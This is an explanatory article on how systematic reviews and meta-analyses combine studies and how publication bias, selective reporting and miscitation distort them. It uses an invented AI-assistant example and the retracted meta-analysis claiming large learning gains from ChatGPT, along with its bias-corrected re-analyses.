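# Evidence synthesis and selective citation in disputed research on AI capabilities and safety

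## How studies are combined, and how a literature can mislead

Evidence synthesis combines separate studies to answer a question that none of them settles alone. Medicine has long had formal methods for it, and researchers now apply them to questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether students learn more with a chatbot, whether programmers finish sooner with a coding assistant, and whether a language model would help someone make a biological weapon. Competent teams often disagree on these questions. One team may give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its volunteers and find that their work improves a great deal. Another may run what looks like the same experiment and find no improvement, though neither team has made an identifiable mistake. A reader must then decide what the two results show together, and also ask how many other results exist and why people cite these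 two.

### Kinds of review

Traditionally, an expert in the field combines studies in a narrative review, choosing which to include and weighing them by judgement. A good narrative review can explain why an experiment came out as it did and consider interviews alongside trials, which no formula does well. But nobody else can see which studies the expert left out. Two experts with opposite leanings can write learned reviews of the same AI question that have almost no references in common.

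In a systematic review, the reviewers set their search and their rules for including studies in advance, and report both. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), the opening chapter of a handbook from Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, describes the aim as collecting all the evidence that fits the rules. Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of the results of several studies into one estimate. People confuse the two terms because the best-known reviews do both. But reviewers can search systematically and decide not to pool the results, and anyone can run a meta-analysis on a few papers they chose by preference.

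For example, Baethge and Jergas (2025) asked in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* how often medical papers misstate the works they cite. They settled the question first and preregistered their methods, recording them publicly before they saw the data. The order matters because, as Lasserson and colleagues explain, what reviewers already know about the evidence can shape the question they ask, the studies they include and the comparisons they make. A written protocol only partly limits this influence, since a specialist has usually read some of the studies before drafting it.

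Baethge and Jergas searched medical databases and reference lists without restricting language, and included dissertations and conference abstracts as well as journal papers. Cochrane requires its reviewers to search this broadly because a study's findings can affect the language and form in which it is published. The databases yielded 5,094 records. Studies of quotation errors in medical writing were eligible unless they examined citations of only one paper, since people tend to check papers they already suspect are misquoted. At least two people screened the records independently. They read 52 reports in full and kept 18 new studies, adding them to 28 from Baethge and Jergas's earlier review.

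Two reviewers then extracted the figures from each study. Some of the original researchers had counted errors per quotation and others per reference. Since authors often quote the same reference more than once, counting per reference inflates the error rate. Baethge and Jergas therefore estimated the missing number of quotations for 22 studies. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24, so the adjustment probably lowered the overall figure. Baethge and Jergas also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct could have pushed the result one way. Cochrane prescribes a standard tool for randomised trials, but none existed for studies of quotation, so they adapted a nine-point checklist. The ratings had no clear relation to the error rates. Finally, they combined all 46 studies and found that 16.9% of quotations were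 wrong in some respect.

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a systematic review should report so that outsiders can check it, from the full search terms for every database to the reviewers' competing interests. In a dispute, the most useful item is the list of studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, with the reasons. A critic can then see whether an inconvenient study failed a rule or was left out without explanation. The checklist covers disclosure, and Page and colleagues warn against using it to grade how well a review was done.

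Even a disclosed search can miss relevant studies. For their review *Scientific citations favor positive results* (2017), Bram Duyx and colleagues looked for every study of whether scientists prefer to cite favourable results. Peter Gøtzsche writes in the James Lind Library's *Citation bias* that they missed his 1987 paper on the subject and a later one from his group, though both had "reference bias" in the title. Three of the reports included in the review cited the 1987 paper.

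### One estimate from five studies

Suppose five teams each test whether an AI assistant improves people's work. Each team randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without the assistant, and graders score the results.

The teams used different tasks and marking scales, so their raw scores cannot go into one sum. An effect size puts them on a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples:

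d = (average with AI − average without AI) / pooled standard deviation

g ≈ d × (1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9])

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The correction goes back to a 1985 textbook by Hedges and Olkin, and MRC CBU's *How do I compute a Hedge's g from a Cohen's d*, a note from a Cambridge research unit, recommends it for total samples below about twenty. If the assisted group averages 75 marks, the other group 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. With ten people in each group g comes to 0.48. With ninety in each, the correction changes only the third decimal place. (Where the outcome is plain success or failure, reviewers usually work with a ratio such as the risk ratio, the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other.)

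| Study | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.61 to 1.19 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.19 to 0.39 |
| E | −0.1 | −0.39 to 0.19 |

Each study has a standard error of 0.15, about what ninety people per group would give. The standard error measures how much an estimate tends to vary by chance, depending on who took part. Its square is the study's sampling variance v, here 0.0225. A reader who only counts verdicts finds three studies in favour and two undecided, but misses the sizes of the effects and the wide gap between the intervals for A and E.

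Meta-analysts take a weighted average instead. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the Cochrane handbook's chapter on the subject, describe two main versions. In a fixed-effect analysis the analyst assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, and gives each study the weight 1/v, so that precise studies count for more. In a random-effects analysis the analyst assumes that each study has its own true effect, and that these true effects follow a distribution, usually a normal one. Real variation in the effect between studies is heterogeneity, and tau² is its variance. The random-effects mean M is then

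M = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + tau²)

Because tau² is the same for every study, adding it makes the weights more equal. If study A had nine times as many participants, its standard error would be 0.05. With fixed-effect weights, it would supply 69% of the total and raise the mean to 0.69. With random-effects weights, at the tau² worked out below, it would supply 22% and the mean would be 0.38. The reasoning is that a very large study can estimate its own effect precisely but is still only one example of how effects vary. The drawback, as Deeks and colleagues point out, is that the random-effects method gives small studies more influence even if they exaggerate the effect.

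For most questions about AI, the random-effects assumption is more plausible, since no two teams use the same model, task and people. Analysts do not always use a random-effects model when studies differ. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examines 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used one, 26 of which had potentially moderate or large heterogeneity.

In the invented example all five standard errors are equal, so the weights are too, and M is the plain average, 0.36. The next job is to ask how much of the spread around 0.36 is real. The statistic Q adds up each study's squared distance from the mean, divided by its sampling variance:

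Q = Σ (gᵢ − M)² / vᵢ = 28.1

If all five studies shared one true effect, Q would average 4, the number of studies minus one. Q is 28.1, so I², the share of observed variation not due to chance, is (28.1 − 4) / 28.1, or 86%. The five results have a variance of 0.158, of which chance accounts for 0.0225. The remaining 0.136 is tau², and its square root, tau, is 0.37, the standard deviation of the true effects.

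Authors who report only I² leave out the more important number, tau², which measures how much the real effects vary. I² is a proportion, and it depends on how large the studies are. With tau² fixed at 0.136, I² would fall from 86% to about 60% if the studies had a quarter of the participants, and rise to 98% if they had nine times the original number. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026), a tutorial for health researchers, advises against calling any value of I² low or high. Deeks and colleagues still offer rough bands, in which 86% counts as "considerable", but warn that such thresholds can mislead.

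The standard error of the average is √(0.158 / 5), or 0.178, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.71. That just excludes zero, so an abstract would probably report that AI assistance works. But this interval is calculated as if tau² were known, and five studies give only a crude estimate of it. Brini and Leung prefer the Hartung-Knapp method, which allows for that uncertainty and here gives an interval of −0.13 to 0.85. Whether the average effect is "significant" therefore depends on a choice of method that few readers would notice.

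Someone about to introduce an AI assistant in a new place has a different question, namely what will happen there. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study would probably fall:

M ± t × √(tau² + SE(M)²)

SE(M) is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies falls. Deeks and colleagues use t with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of studies, which gives a range of −0.77 to 1.49. An older, more cautious convention subtracts two, leaving 3 degrees of freedom, and gives about −0.94 to 1.66. Either way, the true effect in the next study could be anything from serious harm to an enormous benefit. The result the new team measures would also include sampling error.

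The average effect can be above zero even when the next study's result is hard to predict. The confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known, while the prediction interval also reflects how much effects vary between studies. If there were fifty studies with the same spread instead of five, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.25 to 0.47, and few people would doubt that the average effect was positive. The prediction interval would still run from −0.39 to 1.11, because adding studies makes the estimate of tau more precise but doesn't make tau smaller. Baethge and Jergas's review shows the same pattern, with a confidence interval for the misquotation rate of 14.1% to 20.0% and a prediction interval of 5% to 46%.

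Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose that reviewers also report the proportion of comparable studies they expect to show a worthwhile benefit or a harm. In the example, a normal curve with mean 0.36 and standard deviation 0.37 puts about 16% of true effects below zero, which represent settings where the assistant would make results worse. This proportion is easier to act on than an interval, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of tau. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only when there are at least five studies, and Brini and Leung would prefer ten.

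Researchers disagree about whether to average such results at all. Brini and Leung argue that varied studies belong in the same analysis if the broad question makes sense, and that analysts should explore the variation. Deeks and colleagues are more cautious, and list leaving out the average as a legitimate choice when studies differ in direction as well as size. Their caution matters even more for AI, because the average depends on which experiments people happened to run. If three more teams repeated study A and got 0.9 each time, the mean would rise to 0.56 even though the assistant's effect on its users had not changed.

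### Moderators

The obvious next move is to look for whatever separates A and B from the rest. Suppose that A and B took place in laboratories, and C, D and E were field studies in ordinary workplaces. The laboratory mean is 0.75 and the field mean is 0.10. Setting now looks like a moderator, a feature of studies that goes with larger or smaller effects. Analysts test this with a subgroup comparison or, more generally, a meta-regression, in which they predict the effect size from features of the studies:

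gᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 for a laboratory study and 0 for a field study, uᵢ is real variation that setting doesn't explain, and eᵢ is sampling error. The example gives b₀ = 0.10 and b₁ = 0.65. Adding setting to the equation lowers tau² from 0.136 to 0.019, which could be read as setting explaining six-sevenths of the disagreement.

The comparison is much weaker than it sounds. Every team in the example assigned its participants at random, so within each study the AI assistant is the only systematic difference between the groups. But nobody randomly assigned the studies to a setting. The laboratory experiments may also have used shorter tasks, students instead of staff, or easier marking. They may have been run later, and later AI studies usually test more capable models. Any of these differences could produce the gap of 0.65. In a medical example from Deeks and colleagues, the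 age of a sibling who donates bone marrow may predict how well a transplant works, but the real cause is probably the patient's age, which tends to be close to the donor's. Measuring the effect of setting would require randomising it, for instance by assigning similar workers to use the same assistant either in a laboratory or at their own desks.

Combining studies can also hide a moderator. If novices gain more than experts within every experiment, but every team recruited a similar mixture of the two, a meta-regression on average experience will not detect the difference. Deeks and colleagues make this point about patients' ages.

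The small number of studies is another problem. A standard regression test on the five results gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time if setting made no difference and effects were normally distributed. Without the normality assumption, the evidence is weaker. There are ten ways to choose two studies out of five, so a label unrelated to the results would apply to just A and B one time in ten. Analysts also usually have several labels to try. If five irrelevant features are each shared by two of the studies, the chance that at least one applies to just A and B is 41%. This is why Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and ask reviewers to name a few moderators in advance and give a reason for each. They concede that naming moderators in advance is hard when everyone has already seen the results.

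When laboratory studies have a significant average effect and field studies do not, a common mistake is to conclude that AI helps only in laboratories. The field studies may contain too little information to show an effect. The valid test compares the average effects of the two groups directly.

### Four distortions

So far we have assumed that the five studies are the full record and are correctly reported. This assumption can fail in four ways, at different points between the experiment and the reader.

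Publication bias is the tendency for some results, usually positive ones, to be published more often than others. If studies D and E stay unpublished, the mean of the remaining three is 0.6 instead of 0.36. The confidence interval becomes 0.26 to 0.94, which excludes zero, and tau² falls by half. The literature then looks both more favourable and more consistent, even though all three published papers are honest. The moderator effect also shrinks. With two of the three field studies missing, the gap between laboratory and field falls from 0.65 to 0.45.

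Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of the studies that people carried out, and such lists are rare. One comes from a programme that runs survey experiments for American social scientists. Franco and colleagues, in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), traced 221 of its studies and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, a follow-up on later projects, reports that researchers still choose not to write up insignificant results, but much less often than in the decade before.

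Drug regulation supplies another list of studies, because a company must register in advance every trial it plans to use in seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's files therefore include trials that failed. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, used those files to follow 105 trials of antidepressants. The FDA judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies published 52 of the positive trials and only 25 of the others.

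Publication bias can favour null results over positive ones. Leng and Leng, in *Unintended Consequences*, report an analysis by Michal Kicinski and colleagues of 1,106 Cochrane meta-analyses. In those about safety, results that gave no evidence of harm were 78% more likely to be included than significant evidence of harm. People who study AI risks and people who sell AI products may well prefer different findings, so a reader cannot assume which kind of result is missing. Researchers use statistical tests and corrections to infer the missing studies from the pattern of the published ones. These methods often rely on a small-study effect, in which small studies report larger effects than big ones, but publication bias is only one possible cause of that pattern.

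In selective reporting, researchers publish a study but include only some of its outcomes, analyses or runs. Suppose teams D and E measured speed as well as quality, found effects on speed of 0.4 and 0.3, and reported only those. The mean over the five studies is now 0.50. A search for unpublished studies would find nothing, because all five were published, and only a comparison with the teams' original plans would reveal the switch. De Vries and colleagues could make that comparison, and found that of the 25 published trials the FDA had not accepted as positive, ten looked positive in print because researchers had dropped unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one.

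Some of the 15 that remained showed what de Vries and colleagues call spin, in which authors accurately report a disappointing result but still conclude that the treatment works. One article reported a non-significant main result yet claimed a marked antidepressant effect. Spin does little harm to a meta-analysis, which combines only the numerical results, but it badly misleads readers who rely on abstracts. Four of the 77 published trials were reported unambiguously as showing that the drug had not beaten placebo, although about half of all the trials had failed to show that it did.

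Selective citation comes later still, when people writing about the published studies cite those that favour a claim and pass over comparable ones that do not. An enthusiast for AI assistants can cite A and B, with a mean of 0.75, while a sceptic can cite D and E, with a mean of zero. Both are citing real experiments correctly, and their readers will think the evidence is clear. Among the antidepressant trials, the positive ones drew 92 citations on average and the negative ones 32, perhaps partly because positive trials tended to appear in better-known journals. Duyx's team found that articles whose authors explicitly claimed support for their hypothesis drew 2.7 times as many citations as others. According to Gøtzsche's account of the same review, articles with statistically significant results drew 1.6 times as many. Citing authors seem to respond more to a study's stated conclusion than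 to its data.

A few papers can shape how the rest of a field cites the evidence. Leng and Leng describe the neurologist Steven Greenberg's investigation of a claim, repeated as fact in some 200 papers, about a protein in a muscle disease. He found twelve papers that had tested the claim, six for and six against. Of 214 later citations to the ten earliest of these papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones and 6% to the six unsupportive ones. Four review articles, none of which mentioned the contrary evidence, lay on 95% of the citation paths that led back to the original data.

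Selective citation does not require bad faith. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop describes giving talks for a year or two on the genetics of children's language disorders, in which she cited three twin studies that agreed and forgot a fourth that did not. She knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with the people who ran it, but she noticed the omission only when she searched the literature for a review. A systematic search is the natural remedy, provided that the searchers do more than follow other people's reference lists.

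The last distortion is citing a study for something it does not show. Baethge and Jergas separate minor errors, such as reporting "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, from major ones, such as supporting a firm claim about a disorder with a source that never mentions it. Their review found major errors in about 8% of quotations in medical writing, a rate that has not improved since the 1980s. Of the 46 studies in the review, 36 counted major errors, and most checked ordinary peer-reviewed research articles.

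Misstatements of a study often report its finding but omit its setting. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter about 11,882 hospital patients who had received narcotics, and found four cases of addiction among them. Leng and Leng report that by 2017, 608 papers had cited the letter. Of these, 439 cited it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. A writer who cites studies A and B as proof that AI improves the quality of office work, without mentioning that they were done in a laboratory, makes the same error.

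Systematic reviewers are as prone to miscitation as anyone else. In 2010 Andreas Stang published a critique of a scale that reviewers use to rate the quality of observational studies, calling the scale unacceptable for that purpose. He and his colleagues later read 96 systematic reviews that cited the critique and found that 94 cited it as though it supported the scale.

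## Learning with chatbots: what remains after correcting for publication bias

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of experiments in which some students used ChatGPT and others did not. They pooled 51 studies from between November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot, and February 2025, and reported effects of g = 0.867 on learning performance, 0.456 on students' perception of their learning and 0.457 on higher-order thinking. An effect of 0.867 is very large for education. If marks follow a normal curve, the average student with ChatGPT would outscore about 81% of students without it. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, point out that this would put ChatGPT ahead of intelligent tutoring systems, programs built only for teaching.

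The paper came out in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, says in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026) that it drew almost 400,000 views within a month. Reported citation counts differ because they cover different journals. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* (2026) gives two figures from Springer Nature, 262 citations in the publisher's own peer-reviewed journals and more than 500 overall, but doesn't name an index for the larger number.

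František Bartoš, a statistician who develops corrections for publication bias, re-analysed Wang and Fan's data with several coauthors in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, a preprint (a paper made public before peer review). After they corrected for publication bias, all three effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. They called for well-designed, preregistered experiments. The reliability of their result depends on how well statistical methods can correct for unpublished studies.

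### Inferring the missing studies

For antidepressants, de Vries and colleagues could compare the published trials with the FDA's files. Nobody keeps such files on classroom experiments with chatbots, so analysts have to infer the missing studies from the published ones.

Suppose the true effect of some teaching tool is 0.2 everywhere, and journals print only significant positive results. A study with about 22 students in each group has a standard error of 0.3 and must find an effect of at least 0.59 to reach significance. About one in ten such studies will do so by luck, and their average estimate is 0.73. With about 200 students in each group, the standard error is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.20. About half of these larger studies pass it, and their average estimate is 0.28. A reader of the journals would therefore see larger effects in the smaller studies, although the tool works equally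 well in all of them.

A funnel plot shows this pattern by plotting each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Chance alone should scatter the points symmetrically, more widely towards the bottom. If small studies with poor results are missing, the lower left corner is empty. This asymmetry is hard to judge by eye. *The Perils of Misinterpreting and Misusing "Publication Bias" in Meta-analyses* (Afonso, Ramirez-Campillo and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which 41 medical researchers looked at funnel plots of ten studies each and judged the asymmetry correctly in only 52.5% of cases.

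Egger's regression replaces the eye with a straight line:

g = b₀ + b₁ × SE

The analyst gives precise studies more weight and tests whether the slope b₁ differs from zero. Suppose the line g = 0.1 + 2 × SE fits the studies. The expected effect is then 0.7 for a study with a standard error of 0.3, 0.3 for one with a standard error of 0.1, and 0.1 for an infinitely large study, which would have a standard error of zero. Egger's test uses only the slope, here 2. The Precision Effect Test (PET) uses the same line but takes the intercept, 0.1, as the corrected effect.

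A related method, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error instead. The curve through the same two points, 0.3 and 0.7, is g = 0.25 + 5 × SE², so the corrected effect is now 0.25. Analysts usually combine the two methods as PET-PEESE. They first test whether PET's intercept differs from zero at the 10% level, then report the PET estimate if it does not and the PEESE estimate if it does, because the straight line is right when there is no effect and the curve comes closer when there is one. In the invented case where the true effect was 0.2, a line through the published averages of 0.28 and 0.73 gives 0.05, while a curve gives 0.22. However, a real but modest benefit can fail the first test, and the analyst then reports the estimate that is too low.

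Trim-and-fill corrects for publication bias by making the spread of study results symmetrical. If the large studies centre on 0.2 and two small ones found 0.8 and 0.9, with no matching low results, the procedure removes those two and recalculates the centre. It then puts them back, adds invented mirror images at −0.4 and −0.5, and averages the full set to get the corrected effect. Afonso and colleagues call it "a daring assumption" that studies with those invented results might exist, and would reserve the method for sensitivity analyses, which show how far a conclusion changes under different assumptions.

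None of these funnel methods would work on the five invented AI studies described earlier, because the studies all have the same standard error and so cannot show a relation between precision and effect. Selection models do not need that relation. The analyst assumes that a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value and changes at set cut-offs, such as 0.05, and estimates those chances together with the effect. If non-significant results turn out to be a quarter as likely to be published as significant ones, each published non-significant study represents roughly itself and three others that were never published.

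These methods often disagree, so an analyst can choose the one that gives the answer they prefer. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes a "Catch-22" that makes even an honest choice hard, because analysts need to know the true research conditions to pick the right correction but cannot know those conditions until they correct for the bias.

In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) fit many models and average them instead of choosing one, a method known as RoBMA. Each model assumes either an average effect or none, either heterogeneity or none, and one of nine accounts of publication bias: no bias, six selection rules, PET, or PEESE. This gives 36 models. The models that assume no publication bias start with half of the total probability. Every model then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted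 the observed results.

Suppose there are only two models, one putting the effect at 0.4 and the other at zero. If both start out equally plausible and the first predicts the data three times as well, it ends with a weight of 75% and the average effect is 0.3. Because half of RoBMA's 36 models fix the average effect at exactly zero, its credible interval (the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the models) often has a lower limit of exactly 0.000. This means that the no-effect models have kept some weight, but they may still be less probable than the others.

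### The retraction and the larger re-analysis

The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. According to the retraction note, quoted by 404 Media, the editor acted "owing to concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis", which undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Wang and Fan had not responded to the journal's correspondence. The note didn't identify the discrepancies, so the retraction doesn't show whether the Bartoš re-analysis is correct.

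Lawson and colleagues did find errors when they read the studies. Thirty-one of the 51 papers that Wang and Fan included were also in an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which reported an effect of 0.70. Of the other 20, one duplicated another paper in the set, one was a retracted article, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. In two more of the 51, the students never used ChatGPT themselves and only worked with material designed with its help. Ilkka Tuomi, another critic quoted by 404 Media, noticed that Wang and Fan had copied Deng's search terms, including the spelling mistakes, and that some of the studies came from low-quality and potentially predatory journals. Any of these problems may have troubled the editor.

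Bartoš and his coauthors then examined the wider field in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, also a preprint. They pooled 1,840 effect sizes from the studies inside 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. Working with the studies matters because different meta-analyses can include some of the same ones, as Wang and Fan's and Deng's do, so the 67 averages are not independent findings.

They found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After adjustment, the average effect was 0.196, with a 95% credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323. This is about a third of the unadjusted average, so the unadjusted average must have been near 0.6. The adjusted effect isn't negligible. If it is right, and marks follow a normal curve, AI would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

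The prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908. That implies a standard deviation between true effects of roughly 0.87, and if those effects are normally distributed, about 41% of them are below zero. At the lower end of the interval, the average student with AI would do worse than more than nine in ten students without it. It seems unlikely that teaching with AI does this much harm, or as much good as the upper end suggests. Differences in what the studies measure, what they compare and how carefully they do so probably explain the width of the interval as much as the software does.

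None of the moderators that Bartoš and his coauthors tested identified a kind of use with consistent benefits, and studies published before and after 2023 did not differ substantially. The second result counts against the expectation that ChatGPT's arrival changed the picture. They conclude that broad claims of learning gains are premature and that the evidence cannot support policy recommendations. Even so, they call a positive effect plausible before considering the evidence, in a passage quoted in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* on Williamson's blog, Code Acts in Education.

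### What the control group was doing

Corrections for publication bias cannot remove a flaw that the published studies share. If every experimenter gives the ChatGPT group extra help, large experiments will exaggerate the effect as much as small ones, and the funnel plot will look symmetrical.

Lawson and colleagues looked for this flaw in both meta-analyses. They counted the teaching as matched if both groups got the same kind of support. For example, if ChatGPT gave feedback, the control group also had to receive feedback from someone, though it didn't have to be identical. In one well-matched study, students discussed a topic either with ChatGPT or with a teacher trained to hold the same sort of dialogue.

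Of the 46 comparisons that could be coded from Wang and Fan's set, the teaching matched in 4 (9%) and differed in 17 (37%), and the published description was too thin to tell in 25 (54%). In 16 of the 17 unmatched comparisons, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. Deng's set was only a little better, with 11 matched comparisons out of 63. Missing information is therefore a larger problem than proven confounding, and it is unclear whether most of the studies compared unlike teaching.

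Some of the tests were unfair. Of the 46 comparisons, 36 measured learning directly instead of asking students how they felt about it, but in 8 of those 36 the ChatGPT group could use the chatbot during the test. In one study in Deng's set, the experimental group translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it unaided, which measures how well ChatGPT translates and shows very little about what the students learned.

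Of the 28 comparisons in Wang and Fan's set with a proper test, the ChatGPT group did significantly better in 18. Only 2 of those 18 had matched teaching, practice and time. Confounding may have produced the other 16 results, but none of the six comparisons that ended in a tie had demonstrably matched conditions either. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that too much information is missing to firmly link confounding to good results.

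How much the flaw matters also depends on the question. A school that may replace its lessons with a package built around ChatGPT can learn from an unmatched comparison whether the package works better, but not whether ChatGPT caused the improvement. Lawson and colleagues accept this distinction. They object to researchers who test a package and then credit the chatbot.

In *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich and colleagues audited some of the Deng experiments and found that only a small minority described the treatment, gave the control group a meaningful activity and used a valid test of learning. They conclude that pooled effects may therefore overstate or understate the benefit.

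In an audit of meta-analyses, also a preprint, which Williamson quotes, Patrick O'Neill found that none of those he examined gave a valid basis for its claims. None had a coherent definition of what it was measuring or assessed publication bias adequately, and all had severe heterogeneity. O'Neill also reports misapplied and miscalculated statistics. Unlike a miscalculation, severe heterogeneity is a property of the underlying studies, and a careful reviewer who reports it has made no mistake. The audited meta-analyses were heavily cited, so they are the ones people rely on, but they may not represent every review in the field.

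Teachers rely on such reviews. Australian Catholic University's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, cites "five high-quality meta-analyses" as its evidence, including one that covered 85 studies and found very large effects.

### Testing the corrections

Corrections for publication bias also need scrutiny, and the best available check compares corrected meta-analyses with large replications of the same experiments. Bartoš and colleagues did this for 15 psychological effects, using replications that journals had agreed to publish whatever the result, so publication bias should not affect them.

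| Method | Average estimate divided by replication estimate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random-effects average | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.26 |
| Selection model (three parameters) | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| RoBMA | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Uncorrected averages were more than two and a half times too large, and trim-and-fill barely helped. RoBMA did best overall, although the comparison covered only 15 effects and was run by RoBMA's developers. How often RoBMA was inconclusive matters more for the dispute over ChatGPT. Of the eight effects that the replications confirmed, RoBMA found strong evidence for two and was inconclusive on six. Of the seven for which the replication found nothing significant, it was inconclusive on six and wrongly found strong evidence for one. Finding "no evidence" after a correction like this is therefore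 weak grounds for thinking that an effect is zero, because the method gives much the same result for most real effects.

The answer also depends on which models enter the average. Bartoš and colleagues applied an early version of RoBMA to nine notorious experiments that appeared to show people sensing the future. It strongly supported precognition, with the data fitting an effect about 98 times better than no effect. When they added selection rules that favour only positive results, the ratio fell to about 2, and when they also added PET and PEESE, the evidence leaned slightly against precognition. Researchers know roughly what the right answer is for precognition but not for chatbots, so they can't tell in the same way whether the list of models is complete.

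Heterogeneity is the biggest problem for the corrections. Simulations cited by Bartoš and colleagues show that PET-PEESE becomes unreliable when the standard deviation of true effects reaches 0.5, when there are ten or fewer studies, or when all the studies are small. Some reviewers set such limits in advance. The protocol *Non-criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural radicalisation amongst children*, for instance, allows PET-PEESE only with more than 20 studies and heterogeneity below 80%. The AI-in-education literature has plenty of studies, but its implied standard deviation of 0.87 is far above 0.5.

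Selection models handle heterogeneity better in simulations, but in real data they often correct too little because journals rarely decide based on the p-value alone. The adjusted figure of 0.196 combines estimates from models with different weaknesses, and it could be too high or too low. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports that simulation researchers recommend using selection models as part of a wider sensitivity analysis rather than as the source of a single corrected estimate.

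Asymmetry can also arise when no studies are missing. Afonso and colleagues list real differences between small and large studies, the choice of effect measure, chance and fraud as possible causes. A small classroom experiment might have a devoted teacher and a test closely tied to the lessons, while a large one spread over many schools might have neither. The small one would show a larger effect because its students learned more or because its test was easier for them. A correction would then wrongly remove part of a real difference.

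The effect measure, Hedges' g, causes a subtler problem because its standard error rises with the size of the effect. With 20 students in each group, the standard error is about 0.32 when the effect is zero and 0.36 when it is 1.5. Large effects therefore tend to appear lower on the funnel plot even without publication bias. The shift is slight for ordinary effects but matters more here, where effects vary widely. RoBMA's software converts effects to another scale before fitting, which should reduce the problem.

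A symmetrical funnel plot is also weak evidence that bias is absent. Egger's test often misses real bias, and Afonso and colleagues cite simulations in which even more than 50 studies were too few to detect it reliably. These limits weaken any precise claim about how much bias there is, but they don't justify returning to the original 0.867, since large replications have repeatedly shown that uncorrected averages tend to be too high. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* applies RoBMA to a large set of psychological meta-analyses and finds that more than half overstated the size of the effect. Research on AI in education is an extreme case by comparison.

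### Reviews that still find a benefit

Some reviewers still report large gains. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, pooled 464 effects from 228 studies and found a correlation of 0.530 between AI use and cognitive outcomes. If the groups were of equal size, that corresponds to a standardised difference of about 1.25, even larger than Wang and Fan's. The average student with AI would outscore nearly nine in ten of those without it, a gap large enough for teachers to notice without a meta-analysis.

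Doo and Park (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement*, found a more moderate average effect of 0.573, based on 86 effects from 22 publications. Only 10 of the 86 came from what they classed as true experiments, with random assignment and tests before and after. Another 18 came from studies without a control group, where students may have improved only because they had been taught in the meantime. They also count attitudes as part of learning achievement. All 22 publications were journal articles or conference papers. Doo and Park concede that a meta-analysis may have been premature only two years after ChatGPT appeared.

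Smaller estimates of the effect on learning are easier to believe. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports g = 0.255 from 37 studies, with a confidence interval of 0.060 to 0.450. This is close to the 0.196 that Bartoš and his coauthors found after correcting for publication bias. The paper also reports effects of about 1.0 for programmes lasting 10 to 15 weeks and almost nothing for those under a week, which would make duration an important moderator. But the studies were not randomly assigned a duration, and the much larger re-analysis found no robust moderator.

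*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) gives a pooled effect on learning to program that stays between 0.06 and 0.21 whichever single study is left out. Egger's test found no asymmetry, and trim-and-fill added no studies. These checks are weak, but the effect is also small, which leaves little for publication bias to have inflated.

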